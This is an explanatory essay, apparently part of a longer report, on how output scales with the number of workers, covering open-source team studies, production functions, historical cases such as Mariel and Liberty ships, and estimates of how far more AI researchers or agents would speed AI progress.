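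Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found in 2016 that output grew much less than proportionally with team size. They studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each, and counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as part of the team. They measured weekly output mainly by the number of characters changed. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, report their estimates that output per member was proportional to team size to the power −0.86, or −0.75 when measured in commits. Total output therefore grew with an exponent of only 0.14, or 0.25 in commits.

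Maillart and Sornette replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of projects. In their own sample, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers, and the superlinear effect faded once more than 30 to 50 people were active at a time. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects with superlinear returns.

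| Method | Projects chosen by Sornette's group | Projects chosen by Scholtes's group |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method matters more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman identified a bias in each method. Sornette's group had apparently dropped estimates that were not statistically significant, which removed many of the low ones. Scholtes's group had included the first days of each project, when a few people often upload a large amount of code that they wrote earlier, and this makes small teams look too productive. The methods had differed by 99 percentage points in the share of projects with superlinear returns. Correcting both biases and using all the projects cut that gap to 49 points.

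Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how the studies define a team. Suppose a project has five regular developers and 100 people who each sent in one correction during the past ten months. Scholtes's method counts 105 members, while Sornette's counts perhaps seven in a typical week. If another 100 people each send in one correction, Scholtes's count nearly doubles, though output hardly changes. But Scholtes's group still found a decline after leaving out one-time contributors, so this can't be the whole explanation. Sornette's method can err in the opposite direction. Just before a release, more developers are active and each may do more than usual, which looks like a superlinear return even if the developers didn't make each other more productive.

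In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues studied a more balanced sample of 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They measured output in eight ways over 42-week periods. Total output grew in proportion to team size raised to a power between 0.66 and 0.80. When they compared teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team cut the average member's output by 22 to 30 per cent, equivalent to a power of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Developers got less done in teams where people spent more of their time editing code that others had written.

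Three of the four researchers had also written the 2016 study, so this was not an independent check. Team size alone explained less than 15 per cent of the variation in productivity, and small teams of the same size could differ ten-thousandfold in productivity. The software used to extract the records can also affect the results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three studies of software projects with four such tools, and in one study the differences were large enough to change the conclusion.

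Output seems likely to grow more slowly than team size in large open-source teams, while in teams of fewer than about 20 it may grow proportionally or slightly faster. None of these studies assigned developers to teams at random, so they can't show how much a given project would gain from more people.

### Hierarchy, modules and standards

Very large organisations avoid most of the communication implied by the pair formula by arranging work so that each person deals with only a few others. The retailer Walmart employs about 2 million people, who form some 2 trillion pairs, but almost none of those pairs ever need to talk.

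A hierarchy is one way to coordinate many workers. If every manager supervises eight people, seven levels of managers can direct about 2.1 million workers. This takes about 300,000 managers, or one person in eight, and that share stays almost the same as the organisation grows. But a hierarchy makes communication slower and less accurate. A message between workers in distant branches passes through 14 handovers, and if each handover loses 5 per cent of the content, only about half arrives. A hierarchy therefore works best when people can settle most questions near where they arise.

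Brooks recommended a small "surgical team", which the programmer Harlan Mills had proposed. One excellent programmer designs and writes the code, and the other members support that person with testing tools, documents and administration. Two hundred people who all deal with each other have 19,900 links between them. If they form 20 teams of ten, in which members deal only with their leader and leaders deal with each other, there are 370 links. Research by Murić and colleagues on open-source projects with fewer than 20 contributors fits the surgical team idea. Gut and Goldman report that productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally.

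Brooks thought that a large team, even a very inefficient one, can be the only way to finish a large project on time. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, with more than 1,000 people at the peak. He imagined giving the work to ten programmers, each seven times as productive as average, and assumed that the team would be another seven times as productive because it needed little communication. They would still have needed ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete.

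Modular design reduces the need to communicate. Engineers divide a product into parts and fix in advance how the parts will connect, so each group can change its own part without consulting the rest. Standards do the same for companies that have no contact with each other. A factory that makes bolts and another that makes nuts need only follow the same thread specification. For a similar reason, Gote and colleagues suggest dividing code into modules for separate sub-teams.

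The Universal Scalability Law illustrates this effect. If each of the 1,000 workers in the earlier example has to stay consistent with only ten others, the consistency term falls from about 100 to 1, and output rises from 6.6 to about 19 times that of one worker. The contention term then limits output. To raise output much further, the organisation also has to remove the shared bottleneck, for example by letting each group approve its own changes. It also needs to know where to divide the product, which is often unclear at the start of a new design.

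### Firms, markets and the size of a team

Economists have asked how large a team should be when coordination is costly. Adam Smith argued that the division of labour makes workers more productive and that the size of the market limits it. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, which first appeared in 1992, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit in modern economies. They include in this cost misunderstandings, shirking, and specialists who demand a larger share because the others can't finish without them. In their model, each member of a team of *n* people produces

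net output per member = B(H, n) − C(n)

where *B* is the benefit of specialisation, *H* is general knowledge and *C* is the coordination cost per member. Both *B* and *C* rise with the size of the team. The best size is the one at which an extra member adds as much to *B* as to *C*.

Suppose *B* is the square root of *n* and *C* is 0.05*n*. Output per member is then highest in a team of 100, where each member produces 10 − 5 = 5 units. Someone working alone produces 0.95 units, so the team produces over 500 times as much as one person. A single team of 1,000 would lose more to coordination than it gained, but ten separate teams of 100 would produce ten times as much as one such team. Returns are therefore superlinear up to 100 people and roughly proportional beyond that, provided that the additional people form new teams. Halving the coordination cost would raise the best team size to 400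 and double each member's output.

Becker and Murphy's "team" can span many firms, such as General Motors and the suppliers of its car doors. A buyer of car doors needs to know their specification and price, but not how the supplier organises its factory. Becker and Murphy follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that prices let people use specialised knowledge that nobody has in full. Markets have coordination costs too, which depend on trust, enforceable contracts and stable laws. Some work is also hard to divide. Most children's doctors don't specialise in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

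Managers' limited attention also restricts the size of a firm. In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, Lucas (1978) modelled an economy in which people differ in managerial talent and become either managers or employees. Each firm has one manager, who supervises its workers and capital, and more talented managers run larger firms. Output rises less than proportionally as the manager supervises more, which economists call a limited span of control. In *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, Rosen (1982) added that in a chain of command, talent at the top raises productivity at every level below, so the best managers control disproportionately large firms.

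Suppose a firm's output is proportional to its workers and machines raised to the power 0.85. One manager with 1,000 workers then produces about 355 times as much as a manager with one worker. Ten equally good managers with 100 workers each produce about 500 times as much, and 100 managers with ten each produce about 710 times as much. Output grows in proportion to workers and machines if the number of equally good managers grows at the same rate. Additional human managers, however, would probably be less talented than the existing ones.

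## When workers multiply but machines, materials and time do not

Inputs other than good managers may also fail to grow with the workforce. Suppose a bakery with ten bakers and two ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day. If the owner opens an identical bakery across town, with its own bakers, ovens, building and flour, the two together make 2,000 loaves a day. Trammell makes this replication argument for ordinary goods. Sometimes the owner can do better than copying, since one large oven may cost less to build and heat than two small ones.

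Suppose the owner instead hires ten more bakers for the original building. They can work a night shift, using ovens that had been idle for half the day, and output may nearly double. Another ten can prepare the next batch of dough sooner, which raises output a little. Once the ovens are full at every hour, hiring more bakers doesn't increase output.

### Ten times the workers with the same machines

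Economists often describe production with the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour, and *A* is technology and everything else. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2, as in the replication argument. In competitive markets, the exponent on labour equals the share of income that goes to workers. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts this exponent at around 0.6 for the United States.

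If the workforce grows tenfold and the machines stay the same, output grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4. Output per worker falls by 60 per cent, and so does the amount that one more worker would add. A thousand times as many workers would produce about 63 times as much. The scaling exponent is 0.6 when labour grows alone and 1 when capital grows in proportion.

Even this is too generous for very large workforces, because the Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. It implies that a million bakers could get a million loaves a day out of the same two ovens. A more flexible formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, allows for a limit:

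Y = (0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by σ per cent. The formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function when σ is 1. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

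When σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 1/(0.4/*K* + 0.6/*L*). If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows, 0.6/*L* shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 1/0.4 = 2.5 but never reaches it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output from 2 times the workers | Output from 10 times | Output from 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
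| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.7 | 1.5 times | 3.0 times | 7.1 times | 8.5 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 4.0 times | 63 times | none |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 5.3 times | 375 times | none |

Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a literature survey with an average of 0.3 and newer studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. All of these estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and equipment. They are weak evidence about a workforce a thousand times larger, which would give firms a strong reason to redesign work around cheap labour.

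### Weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure in the cold led the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task needed to make it, multiplied together. If ten workers each do one task at 99 per cent of the ideal quality, the product keeps about 90 per cent of its full value. If all ten work at 90 per cent, it keeps only about 35 per cent.

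Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one good worker with several poor ones on the same task. Adding workers of the same quality can increase output, but it doesn't reduce the flaws in each product. How far this applies depends on whether anyone can spot a failure. If a step succeeds nine times in ten and a checker can recognise success, two independent attempts raise the chance of success to 99 per cent. Without a reliable check, extra attempts don't help much.

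Jones and Tonetti use a related model in which tasks are complements and plentiful output of one can't make up for scarcity in another. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks, which has the same effect as an unlimited supply of free workers for them. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs and everything else stays the same, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

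times its former level. The ceilings in the table above follow from this formula with *s* at 0.6. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. For all the thinking work that someone could do remotely at a computer, they assume a share of one-third. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 19 per cent with σ at 0.3, by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its former level with σ at 0.75.

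Computing power has grown much faster than productivity. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that the US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year throughout. Jones and Tonetti report that as computers became more plentiful, their share of business income fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if computing and other inputs are complements.

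These ceilings hold only while the set of tasks stays the same. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The figure is rough, partly because the economists used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated. Still, it suggests that a million AI agents that can each do one more kind of task may be worth more than a billion that can't. In their simulations, growth becomes explosive only once machines can do the last of the tasks. That never happens in some versions, and happens around 2060 in the fastest.

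### A sudden influx of workers in Miami

Between April and October 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States. Around half of them settled in Miami, whose labour force grew by 7 per cent within months. If machines are fixed, the Cobb-Douglas function predicts that output rises by about 4 per cent and wages fall by nearly 3 per cent. With σ at 0.5, the predicted fall in wages is about 5 per cent.

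In a 1990 study, the economist David Card compared Miami with four other cities and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers already living there. George Borjas disputed this in 2017. He looked only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school and found that their wages fell by 10 to 30 per cent. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then showed that the survey behind these figures had begun to include more low-earning Black men in this small group at about the time the wages fell, which could account for the whole drop.

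Card's result seems better supported, but it doesn't show that returns to labour were proportional. He measured wages, not output, and a 3 per cent fall would be hard to detect in one city. Miami's machines and methods also did not stay fixed. Ethan Lewis found that workplaces there adopted computers more slowly afterwards than workplaces in similar cities, perhaps because employers had adapted to having more low-skilled workers.

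### Liberty ships

American shipyards expanded much more during the Second World War, from under 200,000 workers in 1940 to about 1.7 million in 1943. Much of this workforce built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that carried supplies to the Allies. The first took 244 days to build, but by 1943 a typical one took about 40. The yards had delivered some 2,700 by the end of the war.

The labour needed for each ship fell by between 12 and 24 per cent every time a yard doubled the number it had built. At 20 per cent, a yard's hundredth ship takes 23 per cent as many hours as its first, so the same workforce can launch 4.4 times as many ships in the same time. Comparing only the number of workers with the number of ships would therefore make returns to labour look superlinear.

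Economists long treated this as a classic case of learning by doing. In 2001 Peter Thompson found in archival records that the yards had kept investing heavily in equipment after they opened, which earlier studies had largely missed. He concluded that capital explained roughly half of the gain usually credited to learning. In the example, that would mean better equipment and learning each made workers about 2.1 times as productive. Some of the speed also came from lower quality, and many hulls cracked.

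A shortage of materials can also limit production, and adding workers doesn't remove that limit. In 1942 the US government cancelled the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins's contract for 200 Liberty ships because there wasn't enough steel, even though his new yard in New Orleans was already under construction.

### Researchers and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If they can replace some experiments with careful thought, a much larger research workforce would be very useful even with the same chips. But if every idea needs a large test, the extra researchers would mostly wait for computing time.

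Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for its research, and estimated σ from how that mix changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

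Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their estimate. In the first, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This implies that computing and researchers are substitutes, with σ at 2.58. The second version assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's latest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies didn't replace experiments with staff. This version put σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

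These answers differ enormously at large scale. Forethought uses a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.7 on thinking work, since labour makes up about 70 per cent of research spending. Under that function, a thousand times as many researchers using the same chips would supply about 126 times the research effort, before any loss from duplicated work. A CES function with the same weights gives about 560 times if σ is 2.58, and no gain if σ is zero and the inputs were in balance to begin with.

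The second estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training. They based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

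Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A company could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents as the labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

How much automating research speeds up AI progress depends heavily on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, though they may learn little this way about what works at the largest scale. If experiments must grow along with the biggest models, the limited data suggest that research automation alone could not set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress.

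Some delays do not depend on the number of chips. A training run can take three months or more, and a thousand times as many researchers would still have to wait for its result. They might shorten the wait by finding more efficient training methods, or avoid it by improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

### How long it takes to build the missing machines

Workers can also build machines, so a shortage of capital need not last. In the earlier example, ten times as many workers produced four times as much. If the economy keeps reinvesting the same share of its output, investment also quadruples, and the stock of machines grows until it too is ten times as large. Output then reaches ten times its original level, as the replication argument predicts.

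How soon this happens depends on how much of the capital stock the economy normally replaces each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that 5 per cent wears out annually. Starting from a stable stock, the Cobb-Douglas function then gives 5.8 times the original output after ten years and 7.5 times after 25. If machines wear out at 25 per cent a year, which may be more accurate for AI chips, and investment is high enough to replace them, output reaches the same levels after two and five years. Reinvesting a larger share of output would speed up growth in both cases.

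These figures assume that new machines arrive as soon as somebody pays for them, but new chip factories and data centres take years to build. A single AI company can outbid others for chips for a while, but the world as a whole has to wait for the factories. Epoch AI adds that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if the semiconductor industry, and probably its suppliers, used it widely. AI agents that work only at computers could help design a factory but not build it. Forethought expects more capable AI and robots to eventually make industry itself grow explosively. It allows for lags of a few years before greater research effort produces better technology, but argues that they would only delay rapid progress.

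## Duplicated effort in research and search

Even researchers with all the laboratories and chips they need can waste effort by discovering the same things. Unlike a second loaf of bread, which can feed another person, a second discovery of the same fact adds almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, and although the two proofs may have contained different useful methods, they established the same theorem.

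Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains that this gives the economy as a whole increasing returns, since one idea can make everyone who uses it more productive. These returns come from using ideas that have already been found, however, and more people looking for ideas may not find them proportionally faster.

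If researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally promising questions at random, without knowing what the others have picked, 100 researchers will cover about 95 questions, 1,000 will cover about 632, and 10,000 will cover practically all of them, with an average of ten people on each. The scaling exponent falls from about 0.95 at 100 researchers to 0.58 at 1,000 and almost 0 at 10,000. A manager who assigned the questions could prevent duplication among the first 1,000 researchers, but the next 9,000 would have no new questions to work on.

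Competition can make duplication worse than random choice would. Say ten laboratories can each try one approach to a problem, and approach A has a 30 per cent chance of working while approach B has 20 per cent. If every laboratory wants the best odds for itself, all ten choose A, and the chance that anyone solves the problem is 30 per cent. If one tried B instead, that chance would rise to 44 per cent. A company that directs all its own AI agents could arrange this split more easily than ten rivals could.

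### Many attempts at the same problem

Sometimes duplication is deliberate, because nobody knows which attempt will succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In other searches, every attempt produces something and the searcher keeps the best. If the attempts' quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the last column of the table gives the expected quality of the best attempt, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average.

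| Attempts | Chance of success if *p* is 1 in 100 | Chance of success if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Expected best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 4.9 |

Returns are almost proportional to the number of attempts as long as the overall chance of success remains low. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts are about 950 times as likely to produce a success as one attempt. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, a thousand attempts produce about ten successes, though only one is needed.

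Large numbers are most useful on problems that a single attempt almost never solves. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to work. For example, if success is worth 1,000 times the cost of one attempt, it pays to make 44 attempts at once when each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and 230 when each has a 1 per cent chance.

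Scherer also found that combining parallel and sequential attempts is more profitable, although more than two rounds add little. In the example with a 1 per cent chance, a firm could make 115 attempts and then another 115 only if they all failed. The overall chance of success would still be 90 per cent, but the firm would make about 151 attempts on average instead of 230. Success may take twice as long, however, so making all the attempts at once suits a firm with spare workers and little time.

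Making more attempts and keeping only the best usually brings steeply diminishing returns. If new training recipes for an AI model cut its training cost by 5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of ten recipes saves about 8 per cent, the best of 1,000 saves 11.5 per cent and the best of a million saves 14.7 per cent.

Returns are much better if a few attempts are worth vastly more than the rest. In some such distributions, outcomes ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare. The expected value of the best outcome then grows as the square root of the number of attempts, so making a thousand times as many attempts raises it about 32-fold. The value of drugs, patents and start-up companies may be closer to this pattern than to a bell curve.

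These figures also assume that somebody can tell which attempt is best. If the errors in judging quality vary as much as the quality itself, the attempt that looks best out of 1,000 is on average only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect judgement, about 55 attempts would be enough to find one that good. When work is hard to check, better checking can help more than making more attempts.

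### Workers who think alike

Workers are rarely independent, because people with the same training make similar mistakes. Copies of one AI model have even more in common. Suppose *n* workers each estimate the same quantity, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If each estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of all the estimates has a variance of

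v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent workers to which the group is equivalent:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging removes the errors that differ between workers but leaves the ones they share, so the effective number of independent workers can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand workers count as about 10 independent ones, and so do a million. A thousand workers count as 91 if the correlation is 0.01, and as 2 if it is 0.5.

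Correlation does much less harm when the group only needs one very good answer. If the quality of the attempts has a correlation of *r*, the best attempt is expected to exceed the mean by √(1 − *r*) times as much as it would if the attempts were independent. At *r* = 0.1, the best of a thousand attempts is still about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, as good as the best of more than 500 independent ones. A thousand similar agents could therefore be poor at forecasting an election but good at finding a faster program, if they can test the programs. Even then, adding more copies won't turn up an idea that all of them overlook.

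AI copies can come to differ through their work, as when one spends a month on chip design and another spends it on data collection. Trammell calls the current similarity of AI copies a severe limitation, but expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Dividing the work already helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI research agents that shared their findings and took specialised roles produced programs that ran with 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less delay than those from agents that explored independently.

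### The research equation

Economists usually represent the effect of duplication on a whole field with this equation:

speed of progress = c × N^λ × A^φ

*N* is the number of researchers, *A* is their level of technology, and *c* is a constant. Lambda (λ) is the scaling exponent for researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, they don't get in each other's way, but if it is below 1, there is a parallelization penalty, which economists also call the "stepping on toes" effect.

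The exponent phi (φ) describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is positive, they make further progress easier, as better microscopes do for biology, and if it is negative, they make progress harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Growth at a steady percentage requires each year's improvement to be larger than the last, so it takes more and more researchers whenever φ is below 1, even if it is positive.

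In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. They found that in many industries productivity had fallen sharply while the number of researchers rose. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

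Eighteen times as many researchers brought no faster growth in chips, but very different values of λ fit this record. Chips went through some 20 doublings in about 40 years. If λ is 1, so that researchers never duplicate each other's work, a φ of 0.79 explains the whole record, and all of the extra researchers were needed because ideas became harder to find. If λ is 0.25, a φ of 0.95 fits equally well, and most of the extra effort went into duplication. The two explanations differ only in the effect of a sudden tenfold rise in the number of researchers, which would make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1 but only 1.8 times as fast if λ is 0.25.

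Cunningham and colleagues derive the general result that, while technology grows at a steady rate, its growth rate divided by that of research effort equals λ/(1 − φ). Long-run growth data can therefore be used to estimate this ratio but not λ itself. Tadepalli adds that technology has no natural unit, so such data cannot separate λ from the other exponents in his model.

### Estimates of lambda

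To isolate λ, economists need the number of researchers to change while the technology they start from stays much the same, or they must control for technology statistically. In a 2020 meta-analysis of published estimates, Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 15 per cent, and having a thousand times as many makes progress about four times as fast.

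The average is weak evidence about AI research. The underlying studies count new ideas using measures such as patents, which differ enormously in value. Governments and firms may also add researchers because progress has slowed, which would make extra researchers look less useful than they are. Nobody has observed a country or an industry multiply its researchers a thousandfold within a few years.

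Estimates for AI research are very different. Chan and colleagues averaged Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of the field and got a λ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would help each other far more than they duplicated each other's work. That could happen in a young field where people build quickly on each other's results. But computing power was also growing very fast in those years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Ho and Whitfill also counted only people who had published papers in each area, which can leave out researchers in neighbouring fields who contributed to progress.

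Forecasters have mostly chosen an exponent between these extremes. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used 0.7 in his 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate human work. Lowering it to 0.1 delayed the predicted dates by only two or three years. Forethought used 0.75 in 2025.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power. The ordinary company has 4,000 employees. The slow company has 800, none better than the ordinary company's median employee, and a fiftieth of the time to work. The automated company has 200,000 AI workers, all as good as the best human researchers and each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt considered applying an exponent of 0.4 to the increase from 4,000 to 200,000 workers. He described this as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and believed it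 came from studies of software engineering.

| Lambda | Source | Basis | Speed of progress with 50 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | average of published estimates | 2.2 times |
| 0.4 | Greenblatt | assumed, as a harsh case | 4.8 times |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | assumed | 15 times |
| 0.75 | Forethought | assumed | 19 times |
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues | average of estimates for three areas of AI research | about 240 times |

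Only the values in the top and bottom rows come from fitting research data, and they differ by a factor of more than 100. The others are reasonable judgements, but the closeness of 0.7 and 0.75 is not independent evidence, since forecasters in a small field read each other's work.

These figures leave out the shortage of computing power, which reduces the gain further. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) multiply λ by the exponent on researchers in a Cobb-Douglas function of researchers and chips. If λ and that exponent are both 0.7, the exponent for adding researchers alone is 0.49, so a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips make progress about 30 times as fast.

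The value of λ also affects how quickly progress accelerates once AI does all of the research. Better software then supplies more researchers, and progress speeds up if λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. Chan and colleagues, using 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for 1 − φ, calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. Halving both values leaves the ratio unchanged and fits steady historical growth just as well, but the tenfold speedup would then take about 32 months.

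### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

All of these forecasts extend a power law far beyond the observed range. In a case it calls conservative, Forethought supposes that research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, and calculates that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress. The calculation applies an exponent, λ, of 0.75 to a nearly ten-million-fold increase in effort. Forethought notes that the exponent might fall, because a growing population of AI researchers would take on the easily divided tasks first. If λ were 0.3 from the start, with the ratio unchanged, the decade would bring roughly 120 years' worth of progress.

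The equation also sets no limit on how fast research can progress. As long as λ is above 0, enough researchers could double the productivity of Trammell's robot factory in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible and proposes a ceiling, which he develops formally in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. At any moment, he argues, either researchers or "parallelization technology" limits research, whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology is whatever lets people or agents divide research, carry it out side by side and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once without stopping the production line, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

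For example, suppose an AI company starts with the equivalent of 1,000 researchers and has tools that would let 100,000 work productively at once. Its research workforce grows tenfold a year, and better tools raise that limit threefold a year. The workforce stays below the limit for almost four years. After six years, the company has the equivalent of a billion researchers but can use only about 73 million of them, and its useful research effort is growing only threefold a year.

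In Trammell's analysis, whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are correct. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

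This weakens an inference forecasters often make from history. When AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, the usual models imply that automated research would accelerate on its own. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In Trammell's model, the evidence shows only that an explosion is possible. He thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data would contain little sign of the ceiling even if it exists.

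Unlimited chips would not remove the ceiling in AI research. Researchers still could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter can take only two values. Storing them all with current technology would require so much space that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and many of those choices depend on earlier results. Each training run is also a long sequence of calculations, which only faster chips or better methods can speed up.

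Trammell expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. Human researchers need years of education and then have to learn how their colleagues work. A new AI agent can start with the same knowledge and context as the others and read their code and experiment logs directly. If the number of agents kept growing, developers would eventually need new ways to coordinate them, and finding those is itself a research problem.

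### Replies to the ceiling

One reply is that automated researchers would be faster and better as well as more numerous. Greenblatt points out that even with an exponent of 0.4, the fiftyfold increase in workers at his automated company is worth about as much as making each worker five times as fast. The AI workers would also think 50 times as fast as people, and the penalty for parallel work doesn't apply to that gain. This is a good argument against treating λ as the main limit on automated research, but it is weaker against Trammell's point about experiments, because a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

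Greenblatt also argues from symmetry. The ordinary company would probably make at least ten times as much progress as the slow one, so the automated company should outpace the ordinary one by a similar factor, unless today's companies happen to be at the size and speed where further increases stop helping. His best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if researchers worked at a tenth of the speed.

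Yet losing workers can hurt much more than gaining them helps. In the field with 1,000 questions, going from 1,000 researchers to 100 cuts the number of questions covered by 85 per cent, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 58 per cent. AI companies have also organised their work around the staff and chips they have, so a company that suddenly lost most of its researchers would do worse than one that had always been small. A commenter on Greenblatt's comparison suggested that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt accepted that the losses from doing research in parallel could be severe in practice.

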